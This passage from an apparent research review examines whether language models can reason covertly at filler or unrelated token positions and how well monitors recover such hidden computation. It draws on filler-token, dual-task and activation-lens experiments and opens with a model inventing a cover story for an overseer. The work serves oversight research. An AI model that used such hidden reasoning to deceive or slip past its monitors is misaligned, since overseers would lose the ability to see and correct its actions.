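*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment with a simple decision of this sort. The prompt included a history of the model's choices between A and B and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It instructed the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping those contents between the happy and sad prompts reversed the model's choice in both directions. The model applied a strategy in a single step, but the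 prompt had named both options, and the rule for choosing between them is familiar from everyday life.

Working out a new strategy would be much harder. To invent a cover story, a model has to consider what the overseer has seen, what explanation would fit, what the overseer might check next, and whether the explanation would survive that check. Each step depends on the previous one, and several require details specific to the situation, so the model can't have learned those answers in advance. These four steps already exceed the three hops in the most generous row of the table, and they cover only one exchange.

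Some evidence suggests that models don't prepare long plans internally, even when they are about to reason in writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether activations at the start of the written reasoning predict its length, as one would expect if the model already had an overview of the steps. The prediction was unreliable for most tasks. It worked well on two, but there the length of the reasoning mostly followed the length of the input, so the model could estimate it without a plan. The prediction failed on a task about paths between points in a network, where input length doesn't indicate how long the reasoning will be. A failed readout doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Wang and colleagues point out about their own probes. A model could also plan the next few steps without any idea of how many will follow.

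## Testing whether empty tokens add hidden reasoning

If a model can work on a problem at positions where the text is unrelated to it, more of these positions should improve its answers. Researchers test this with filler tokens that are irrelevant to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They have the model answer the same questions immediately, with and without filler before the answer, and compare the scores. One question in *Reading Between the Dots*, which uses rows of dots as filler, is "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The model has to recall that Mozart died at 35 and then add 93.

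The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint about any particular answer. It has to come after the question, because the model couldn't use the question in its computation on dots placed before it.

As in the multi-hop tests, the model must not reason in writing, which is hard to prevent. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told Claude Opus 4.6 to count and then answer an arithmetic problem, but it wrote out its working in about 90% of cases. They discarded those outputs. On the rest it scored 91.7%, against 61.7% without filler. This 30-point gain is weak evidence, because the problems a model answers without written working are probably the easier ones. With most models, the researchers prevented written working by starting the reply themselves with the filler and the word "Answer:", so the model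 only had to supply the number.

### Early failures and a small model that learned

The first results were negative. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots. They varied the number of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some. However, on seven of the tests, even the model's real written reasoning added less than five points, so those seven were poor tests of whether extra computation helps. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised the score from 28% to 43%, but dots didn't raise it.

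Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots if the task and the training suit them. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

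The dots can do this work in parallel because none of them needs another dot's result. One dot can add 73 and 27 to get 90 while another adds 01 and 10. In the next layer, each dot can check whether the list contains the string that would bring its sum to zero, which for 90 is 10.

The model was tiny, with four layers and 34 million parameters. It learned to handle lists of six strings with or without dots. On lists of 12, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long.

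The training had to be specific. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half wrote out all the pairwise sums, which showed the model a method that dots can carry out in parallel. A model trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than one without dots. When the written examples were more like human reasoning, checking the second digits only if the first digits added up to zero, the model failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Each step in such reasoning depends on the one before, and filler adds no serial depth. Ordinary text contains much reasoning of this kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they didn't rule it out for larger ones.

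They also roughly estimate how much filler a problem might take. 3SUM involves finding out whether there is an x, a y and a z that satisfy some condition, so it has three nested choices. For k nested choices among n items, nᵏ filler tokens are enough, one for each combination. With 20 items and three choices, that is 8,000 tokens. Adding the strings in pairs, as the small model did, reduces this to about 400. Filler can therefore replace a search through many possibilities, but the number of tokens grows quickly with the number of choices.

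### Large models that benefit without special training

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent commercial models benefit from filler tokens without being trained to use them. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, he found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

Baherwani and colleagues followed this up by testing 13 models on evaluating expressions with five to seven operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on the expressions and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 9 and 11 points on the expressions. None of the models with public weights improved significantly on the expressions, though several did on multiplication. GPT-5.5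 already solved 99.8% of the expressions without filler, so the test can't show whether filler helps it.

The gain didn't depend on telling the model that the filler was there to help. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" over and over as filler, with and without the sentence in the instructions that mentioned it. Multiplication accuracy was 80.7% with the sentence and 80.8% without it, and accuracy on the expressions was 52.5% with it and 51.7% without. A longer prompt alone wasn't enough to produce the gain, since most or all of it disappeared when the researchers moved the filler in front of the question.

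*Reading Between the Dots* tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on a wider range of tasks. One task is solving a system of equations. A typical problem defines bec as 50 and cad as 2bec − 21, adds a few irrelevant variables, and asks for 2cad − 29. Starting from 50, the model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. The table compares each model's accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
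|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations, with smaller numbers, so the last row can't be used to compare the two models. On adding two facts, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so filler must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. The ability to use filler evidently isn't universal, even among models of this size.

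Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well for DeepSeek on the single-fact task, but scrambled counting and scrambled alphabets did about 10 points worse. The gains levelled off as the filler grew longer and shrank when it was very long.

Besides giving a model room to compute, filler can change how the model interprets its task. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animal names. The model had switched from short answers to long outputs.

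An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-235B raises a more serious doubt. Without solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. Those positions couldn't have been working on the problem, so the improvement must have had another cause, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention. A higher score after filler therefore doesn't prove hidden reasoning, and researchers have to examine the filler positions themselves.

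### What the model computes at the filler positions

For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, there is good evidence that the filler positions help process the question. *Reading Between the Dots* first measures attention in DeepSeek. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gives up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3–4%, while the filler receives 13% if there are 10 dots and 18% if there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to one another. Information that used to pass directly from the question to the answer now goes mostly through the dots.

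The researchers then read the activations with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into token scores, as in the early-exit studies. When DeepSeek added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the first few filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

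The two numbers were easiest to read at layers 50 and 51 of about 60, and the sum at layer 59. If the model finished the sum that late, it had almost no layers left for a further step. But the logit lens works best near the final layers, so the model may have had all three values earlier.

Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-235B when the model counted the variables in a piece of code. They trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the activations, averaged over all the filler positions. At layer 75 of 94, the classifier was right 70% of the time when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, and 55% of the time when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped much less. Chance was 20%. This shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it.

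The transplants of stored keys and values, mentioned in the first section, test whether the model uses this information. *Reading Between the Dots* used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and transplanted the keys and values stored at one question's dots into the other question's dots. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second question. It became the model's answer in 13% of pairs.

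On the equations, the other problem's answer rose from 236th place to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6% of pairs. In about 35% of pairs the answer changed, usually to one that fitted neither problem. The stored content clearly affects the answer but seldom determines it alone. The model still has direct access to the original question, which may be why it rarely gives the other problem's answer.

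A more precise version of this experiment used questions with two facts and 50 dots. The first fact had often been readable with the logit lens at 12 positions. Transplanting only those 12 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53 positions in the filler region, and transplanting the other 41 had very little effect. This is strong evidence that the values visible with the logit lens are the ones the model uses, at least on this task.

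### Recovering the hidden values without knowing the answer

The researchers knew which values to look for in these experiments, but an overseer wouldn't, so they also built a procedure that needs no correct answers or training. It converts the vectors at every filler position in the upper half of the network into token scores, then subtracts the average over all questions to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is. It sums the remaining scores across layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model is then given this list, without the question or the answer, and predicts what the first model was working on.

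With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, its first two guesses included the right intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and the model. These figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly. Without a judge, the top two candidates on the list included the right values in 35–85% of cases.

When the task was to add two facts, the judge's advantage came from combining the numbers with the words that explained them. One list contained the Chinese word for boron and the word "Neptune" along with 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. The judge's success rate on DeepSeek's lists fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed everything except numbers, and to 39% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. On the equations, where the nonsense variable names offer no context, the judge added nothing, but the value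 of the queried variable was still among the top two numbers 82% of the time.

This is encouraging for oversight, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told the judge in the prompt what kind of thing to look for, such as two numbers in a calculation. They also chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, which the models had no reason to hide. The researchers suggest that a capable judge might infer an intention to deceive from related words on the list, but they didn't test this.

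### Many copies of one calculation

The researchers also used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning. They mapped where each intermediate value appeared in DeepSeek V3, averaged over 500 problems per condition. Without filler, the values are all at the position that produces the answer, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values keep this layer order but are spread over many positions. When the model writes out its working, each value appears just before the point where the model writes it.

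This evidence suggests that the model uses the dots to repeat the calculation it would have done in a single forward pass, or to spread it across the available positions. It doesn't seem to use them in place of written steps, with step one at the first few dots and step two at the next few. When the model adds two facts, each fact has its own positions, but the two lookups don't depend on each other and can happen side by side. The researchers caution that they compared the two methods only visually and on a single task, and they don't claim to have shown that the methods are different algorithms.

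This would also explain why DeepSeek gained most on the equations, where each step depends on the one before, even though filler can't make a chain longer. DeepSeek already solved 31% of those problems without filler, so the whole chain must fit within its layers at least some of the time. Extra positions could make the computation more reliable, for example by giving the model several attempts at finding the right variable among the irrelevant ones.

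### Filler positions have almost nothing else to do

Predicting the next dot in a row of dots takes hardly any computation, and when the researchers write the filler themselves, the model's predictions at those positions don't matter. Nearly the whole forward pass is therefore available for working on the question. In the middle of a sentence or a program, by contrast, the visible task is already using the layers and the residual stream, and the early-exit results for recent models suggest that few whole layers are idle.

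Pfau and colleagues argue that any text could serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce and comes before something harder. A position's possible contribution would then depend on its spare capacity. If so, the gain from filler is an upper bound on what the same model could gain from an equal number of positions also used for other computation. The bound is low for some tasks, since DeepSeek gained only three points from filler on adding two facts.

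The bound applies only to current models, because training might teach a model to make better use of either kind of position. It also assumes that the visible text is unrelated to the hidden problem. Related text would give the model information it could use that dots don't provide.

Some experiments gave the model a very small visible task. Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2 that its developer trained to reason in writing, was instructed not to reason in words and produced its own filler before answering. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% with no filler to 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. Counting evidently left the model plenty of capacity, and it may have beaten dots because each number takes up more tokens. But the scores include only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the format, and counting is about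 as close to an empty task as a visible task can be.

All of these tests also involve only one line of reasoning, because the hidden work is on the question the model is about to answer. The claim about deception requires the model to work on something else. Baherwani and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding a second instruction to the multiplication task. If the product was odd, the model had to write "N/A" instead of the number. Opus 4.5 did so on 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and remained as accurate as before on the problems where it still had to give the product. Filler produced no significant gain with more complicated rules, such as writing "N/A" when the product leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3.

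A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model could have decided from the last digit of each number, yet it missed more than half of the odd products even with filler. Part of the improvement may come from the model applying this rule more often. About a quarter of random products are odd, so the two percentages are based on roughly 250 problems.

Qwen3-235B never applied the rule without filler. After counting, it applied the rule to 98.8% of the odd products, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. The other model improved only slightly on this second task, with no visible loss of accuracy on the first. Both models had about 200 nearly empty tokens in which to work on the two tasks. If they had been writing an essay or a program at those positions, the second task would have had to compete with that writing.

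## Giving a model two tasks and measuring the cost

Psychologists measure how much two tasks compete by asking people to do both at once. In the operation span task, introduced in 1989, people check a series of sums and memorize a word after each one. The more the sums interfere, the fewer words they remember. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models. The results are relevant to the third condition from the first section, that a hidden line of reasoning must not harm performance on the visible task. Researchers need only the model's answers for these experiments, not its activations.

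### What a sound test needs

The dual-task cost is the loss of performance on either task when a model does both together, compared with doing each alone. As a share of the original score, it is

cost = (score alone − score together) / score alone

with a separate figure for each task. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems on their own and 72% while also working on sums. The cost to the programming is 10%. If its accuracy on the sums falls from 60% to 45%, the cost to the sums is 25%. Both figures matter, because a model can protect one task at the expense of the other. If the researchers scored only the programming, a model that ignored the sums would appear to do both for free.

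The formula needs a correction, because a second task also makes the prompt longer and more complicated. That can lower a model's score even if the extra text requires no work. A control prompt of the same length, without the second task, measures this effect. The cost of the second task itself is then

net cost = (control score − score together) / control score

Written reasoning has to be off for both tasks, because a model that can write out its reasoning may do them one after the other. A sound test also measures each task alone and both together, includes a control of matched length, and reports the scores for both tasks.

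Even a test with all of these features provides little evidence about hidden reasoning if the visible task is so easy that it leaves most of the model's capacity free. The timing of the side task's answer also matters, because a model that answers after finishing the visible text may do all of the side work then and none while writing.

### Two calculations at a single token

In 2024, two researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples of a task) to find out how much it could calculate at a single token. One task used a function f that maps each number from 1 to 30 to a number in the same range, with no two sharing an output. The prompt listed the whole function. If f sends 3 to 17 and 17 to 8, then f(f(3)) is 8. After 900 training examples, the model could apply f up to about six times in a row and give the result as one token, though its accuracy fell as the number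 of steps grew. At seven steps it did no better than guessing.

They then asked for the sum of two such calculations, with separate functions f and g. If a model could run two chains at once, it might manage, for example, five steps on each. GPT-3.5 fell far short of this. The researchers made the task easier by using only the numbers 1 to 6 and including examples with one step or none. The model then learned f(x) + g(y) almost perfectly, but despite several attempts it never learned f(f(x)) + g(g(y)).

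A lack of depth can't explain this failure, because two chains of two steps and a final addition need fewer sequential steps than the single chain of six that the model had learned. Prompt length is also an unlikely cause, because two functions on six numbers take up less room than one function on thirty. The amount of computation may not have been the limit either. The model had some success with one step of f and two of g, but none with two of f and one of g, which takes the same amount of work. The researchers had no explanation for this.

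They got a similar result with expressions that alternate additions and multiplications. The model handled a single expression up to five operations deep. When it had to add the results of two expressions, it learned three operations on one and one on the other, but with three and two its accuracy was low at best. The total number of operations was about the same as for one expression, so the researchers found no evidence of parallel reasoning. However, similar training taught the model to add up at least 50 numbers at a single token. Numbers can be added in any order, so the network can do much of that work in parallel. The model seems to have struggled with two separate calculations when the steps of each had to happen in order.

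This experiment allowed no written reasoning and required both results at the same token, so it has the strictest timing of the tests described here. But the model gave only the sum of the two results, so the score doesn't show which result was wrong. If each result were right 70% of the time, independently of the other, the sum would be right only about half the time even if the two tasks didn't interfere with each other.

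One reader found the failure surprising because other researchers had trained networks to do more in each forward pass, such as processing several inputs together. The reader suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and might be too weak to teach a new skill.

The researchers replied that fine-tuning had made a considerable difference. When they put 50 solved examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 got two steps of one function right about 60% of the time, did poorly at three, and failed even at f(x) + g(y). They had also wanted to bring out abilities the model already had rather than teach it new ones, and they didn't claim that a model of this size could never learn the task. They tried to repeat the test with full fine-tuning on open models but lacked the hardware. The result is therefore evidence about GPT-3.5 after light training,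 and much weaker evidence about what heavier training could achieve or what current models can do.

### Arithmetic after a page of repeated text

An experiment from April 2026 used newer models and gave them a separate visible task. The researchers put an arithmetic problem in the model's instructions, then had the model write "the quick brown fox" between 1 and 240 times, on numbered lines, before answering. The problems had one to ten operations, with 100 problems for each number of operations. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning phase and discarded any reply that showed working.

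When Claude Opus 4.5 answered immediately, its accuracy fell to 50% at about 5.2 operations. This threshold was about 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 3.1 for GPT-4.1. After 240 lines of repeated text, Opus 4.5's threshold was about six operations, compared with about five after a single line. Sonnet 4 improved modestly, and the two OpenAI models showed no clear gain.

The researchers then supplied the repeated lines themselves, up to 10,240 of them. The benefit stopped growing once the lines filled about 5% of the context window (the most text the model can take in), and the largest total gain was about 0.8 operations.

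These thresholds are close to the earlier estimate of at most six steps from the arithmetic trace in Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because some operations in these problems may not depend on one another.

Opus 4.5 can do about five operations when it answers immediately, so nothing in the experiment suggests that it did those five while writing. Only the gain of up to 0.8 operations must come from the earlier positions, which is very little for 240 lines of text. The visible task was also hardly more demanding than producing the filler tokens in the previous section. The researchers discarded replies in the wrong format but didn't otherwise score the visible text, so the experiment can't show whether the arithmetic made the writing worse.

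In one variant, the visible text was prose, which should be harder to write. Opus 4.5 did equally well on the arithmetic whether it wrote the prose itself or the researchers supplied it. A transformer runs the same layers over supplied text as over its own, so the main difference is who chooses the words. The comparison therefore tests whether the model passes results on through its wording, a possibility raised in the section on spare computation. The researchers found no sign that it does. The result doesn't show that writing prose has no effect on the arithmetic.

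Another variant gives weak evidence that the tasks compete. The researchers compared the repeated phrase with vague sentences about solving problems, using the same number of tokens. The repeated phrase helped more, and the model did worst when it had to write the vague sentences itself. More demanding text may leave less capacity for the arithmetic. But sentences about combining the pieces of a problem could also confuse the model about the problem it has to solve, and the researchers didn't measure how demanding either kind of text was.

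### Counting while doing something else

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) includes the controls that the previous two experiments lack. Dai and Fan gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model typically counts exactly up to a certain length, which they call the counting capacity, and then fails abruptly. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

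They then put another task before the row, and the model had to reply with two numbers, the answer to the added task and the count. One added task was a pointer chain, a shuffled list of links from word to word that the model has to follow to the end. In another, the model got a row of digits and a rule for changing it, and had to work out how many times a certain digit would appear afterwards. The grid rule was a two-dimensional version of this task.

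One control was a grid of matched length whose answer was already in the prompt, and the other was a passage with a reading question. Dai and Fan measured each combination five times in two models. The table gives the average counting capacity and, in brackets, how often the model answered the added task correctly.

| Added task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 357 |
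| Control: grid with its answer given | 88.2 (100%) | 324 (100%) |
| Control: reading question | 85.4 (100%) | 367 (100%) |
| Pointer chain | 63.4 (100%) | 332 (100%) |
| Row rule | 87.0 (91%) | 387 (89%) |
| Grid rule | 84.2 (65%) | 291 (92%) |

The pointer chain reduced Sonnet 5's capacity to 0.67 of its value alone, so the uncorrected cost to counting is

(95.0 − 63.4) / 95.0 = 33%

But capacity also fell to 88.2 with the control grid, which required no work. Compared with that control, the net cost is

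(88.2 − 63.4) / 88.2 = 28%

The difference of 24.8 items has a standard error of about 3, judging by the spread of the five measurements, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model followed the chain correctly every time, so the test showed no loss of accuracy on the chain. But a perfect score can't show whether the model had to use more of its capacity to achieve it.

The same calculation for Gemini and the grid rule gives a net cost of (324 − 291) / 324 = 10%. The difference is 33 items with a standard error of about 26, so it could easily be chance. No other combination clearly lowered the count below both controls.

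When Dai and Fan measured each combination only once, the row rule seemed to reduce counting capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Sonnet 5. The effect disappeared when they ran five repeats.

Sonnet 5's results with the grid rule show why both scores are necessary. It counted about as well as it did with the controls but got only 65% of the grids right, even though Dai and Fan had set the grids' size at 60% of what the model could handle alone. The interference may have affected only the added task. The exact drop in accuracy is hard to determine because "handle" means only that the model got grids of a given size right more often than not.

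If two tasks share a limited capacity, a larger added task should leave less for the other. Dai and Fan tried four grid sizes, from 30% to 120% of each model's limit, with one measurement per size. Gemini's counting capacity fell from 322 at the smallest size to 278 at the next, but then only to 270 and 266. Sonnet 5's stayed between 85 and 89 throughout. Single measurements vary too much for firm conclusions, but neither pattern looks like larger grids steadily using up a fixed shared capacity.

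All five pointer chain measurements for Sonnet 5 came out between 62 and 64 items. But one measurement with the reading question also gave 63, and one repeat of plain counting gave 64. Sonnet 5 seems to have a weak spot at about this length, where it occasionally fails even without a demanding second task. The pointer chain may just trigger this failure every time, rather than use up a quarter of some shared capacity. Dai and Fan say that their evidence doesn't distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference.

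The tasks also overlap less than they seem to, because the added task comes before the row and the model could finish most of it before it starts counting. The experiment did not exclude written reasoning either. Gemini reasons in writing before it answers, and Sonnet 5 wrote a median of about 800 tokens of reasoning when it had the grid rule. Writing probably helped little with the counting, since the median change in capacity was zero across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning. But it can help a lot with a pointer chain, because the model can write down each word and find it again in the list.

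In a further test, three open models answered immediately and got at most 7% of the row and grid rules right, so they weren't really doing the added tasks. Qwen3.6-35B's counting capacity still fell when the tasks were added, but the two controls alone reduced it about as much, to 0.56 and 0.52 of its normal value. Without the controls, the drop would have looked like a large effect of doing two tasks at once.

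### Experiments that allow writing

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks with a benchmark called CogLoadBench. A prompt contains several short problems, and the model has to answer one of them. In some versions, it also has to remember three words, count how often "the" appears, or multiply 34 by 26 without writing out the steps, and report the result at the end.

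The model has to solve a word problem, follow a chain of substances that turn into one another, or work out from examples how to change a code. The table shows accuracy on the main problem, averaged over five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Main problem | No side task | Remembering words | Counting "the" | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
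| Chain of changes | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Code from examples | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Most side tasks lowered accuracy by a few points. Accuracy fell most on the code problems, where remembering three words reduced it from 45.0% to 38.5%, a relative drop of 14%. Multiplication reduced it by nearly the same amount, although multiplying should require much more work than remembering words. The loss may therefore come mostly from having an extra instruction to follow.

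Unusually, Llama 3.1 8B did better on word problems when it had a second task. Its score rose from 58.5% to 73.0% when it had to remember three words, and to 70.0% when it had to multiply. Without Llama, the average loss from multiplication on word problems is about 7 points instead of 3.

CogLoadBench lets models reason in writing about the main problem, because the required answer format puts a short explanation before the answer. The instructions require only the multiplication to be done without showing work. Gupta and colleagues also scored only the main answer, so a model could write any number for 34 × 26 instead of calculating it. The table therefore shows how a second instruction affects accuracy on the main problem, but not how much hidden work the models did.

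In a more realistic version, models had to find an answer in a contract or a scientific paper while also answering questions about other documents in the prompt. Scores on contracts fell by 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 25% for two Qwen models. On scientific papers, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 lost more than the Qwen models (31% and 26%, compared with about 20%). So the stronger models didn't consistently lose less when given a second task. The models also wrote out their answers to the extra questions, so this work wasn't hidden.

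Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences word by word, producing text such as "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to answer a question about the sentence while either solving the sums or ignoring them. The sentence and sums were identical in both conditions, so extra text can't account for a difference between them.

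GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misunderstood implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. In the other four models, solving the sums generally made no significant difference, though mixing them into the sentence had already lowered accuracy. Fourteen people took the same test. Their accuracy on implausible sentences was 92% without sums, 84% with sums to ignore and 75% with sums to solve, so about half of the 17-point drop came from having sums in the text at all.

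This design has a good control, but it doesn't test hidden side work because the prompt tells the model to write out every sum and its result before it answers the question about the sentence. The prompt also tells the model to prioritize the sums, which makes worse performance on the sentences more likely. Emura and Sugawara had no condition with the sums alone, and they excluded trials with wrong sums, so the results don't show whether the sentence task made the arithmetic worse.

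Even a formatting rule can act as a second task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that adding one lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 6 to 10 points, with DeepSeek falling from 77.8% to 68.4%. The interference went both ways. As o4-mini was given more maths problems to solve, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 83.6% to 66.7% with the longest series.

In the paper's most dramatic result, o4-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% on a single problem without a formatting rule to 27% on three problems in a row with such a rule. If all three answers have to be right, and each has a 93% chance, the expected score is 80% even without the rule. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining loss comes from the rule and how much from the longer series of problems.

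### The missing experiment

None of these experiments meets all the requirements for a sound test.

| Experiment | Each task alone | Matched control | Both scores | No written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions in GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | No, one combined answer | Yes |
| Repeated phrase, then arithmetic | Arithmetic only | Partly | Arithmetic only | Yes |
| Counting with an added task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
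| Short problems with a side task | Main problem only | No | Main problem only | No |
| Sentences mixed with sums | Sentences only | Yes | Partly | No |
| Exam with a formatting rule | Exam only | No | Yes | No |

The table doesn't include the test that matters most to the claim about hidden reasoning. That test would give a frontier model a demanding visible task and a demanding side task, allow no written reasoning, and score both tasks. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. In the experiment from the first section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic silently while copying a sentence, but copying is too easy to count as a demanding visible task.

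A suitable experiment could build on the arithmetic test with Opus 4.5. The prompt would contain a problem with six operations, which is near the model's limit, and ask for a difficult program followed by the answer to the problem. Five conditions would separate the possible effects:

1. The model writes the program, with no arithmetic problem in the prompt.
2. The model answers the arithmetic problem immediately.
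3. The model writes the program and ignores the arithmetic problem.
4. The model writes the program and then answers the arithmetic problem.
5. The model writes a repeated phrase of the same length as the program and then answers the arithmetic problem.

Comparing the quality of the program in conditions 3 and 4 would show how much performance on the visible task drops. Comparing the accuracy of the arithmetic in conditions 4 and 5 would show how much a demanding visible task reduces the benefit of extra positions. If the model did no better on the arithmetic after writing the program than when it answered immediately, there would be no evidence that it had worked on the problem while programming. The researchers would also have to check the program for intermediate results, which could easily appear in comments and variable names.

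A small drop in accuracy would be hard to detect. If a model solves 80% of programming problems, and researchers use 500 different problems in each condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. They would usually miss a true drop of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,200 problems per condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same problems. An overseer who relied on ordinary benchmark scores to detect hidden side work would have the same problem, and would usually have no score for the same model without the side work to compare against.

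## Reading a second line of thought in activations

Researchers can't tell from scores on two tasks when a model worked on the second one. Recording the model's activations while it writes can help, if they can turn those activations into words. The most direct evidence so far comes from the Jacobian lens experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### How the Jacobian lens works

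To find the words that an activation makes more likely, the researchers take a text and calculate how a small change in the residual stream at position t, after layer l, would affect the final residual stream at t and at every later position t′. If the stream has d dimensions, the result is a d × d table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. They do this throughout 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each and take the average:

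J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a new activation h from layer l, they multiply it by that layer's matrix and treat the result as if it had come from the top of the network:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) · h ) )

Norm rescales the final vector, the fixed matrix W turns the result into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of tokens.

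The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. In a story about Valencia, for example, a direction that stands for Spain might make "orange" more likely. Averaged over a thousand texts, its main effect would be to make words like "Spain" and "Spanish" more likely. The logit lens, which researchers used on the filler tokens, skips the multiplication by J(l) and so treats a middle layer as if it represented information the same way as the last layer. That works in the later layers, but in earlier ones it often gives meaningless fragments where the Jacobian lens already finds intermediate results.

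The lens assigns each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore combine only a few at once, usually up to 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that these limited combinations can produce. It has no neurons of its own, and its patterns share the residual stream with everything else the model represents.

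### Silent arithmetic during copying

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the crooked painting, the lens showed "nine" followed by "seven" at the token "ook". At that token, it also showed "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers, and "answer" and "equals" alongside the result.

The researchers repeated the test with many prompts. The model had to think of a member of a category, evaluate an expression, or count the characters in each line of a passage it was reading. In the first two tasks, a trial succeeded if the target ranked first at any sampled layer on any copied token. When given the instruction, models succeeded on a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. Ten tokens and 25 sampled layers gave the target 250 chances to rank first, but chance can't explain the results, because the success rate without the instruction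 was about zero.

The rate depended on the task. In a related experiment that only required the answer to the sum to rank in the top five, it did so on 95% of trials. Counting was much harder. When a number ranked first in Opus 4.5's readings, it matched the true line width 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction.

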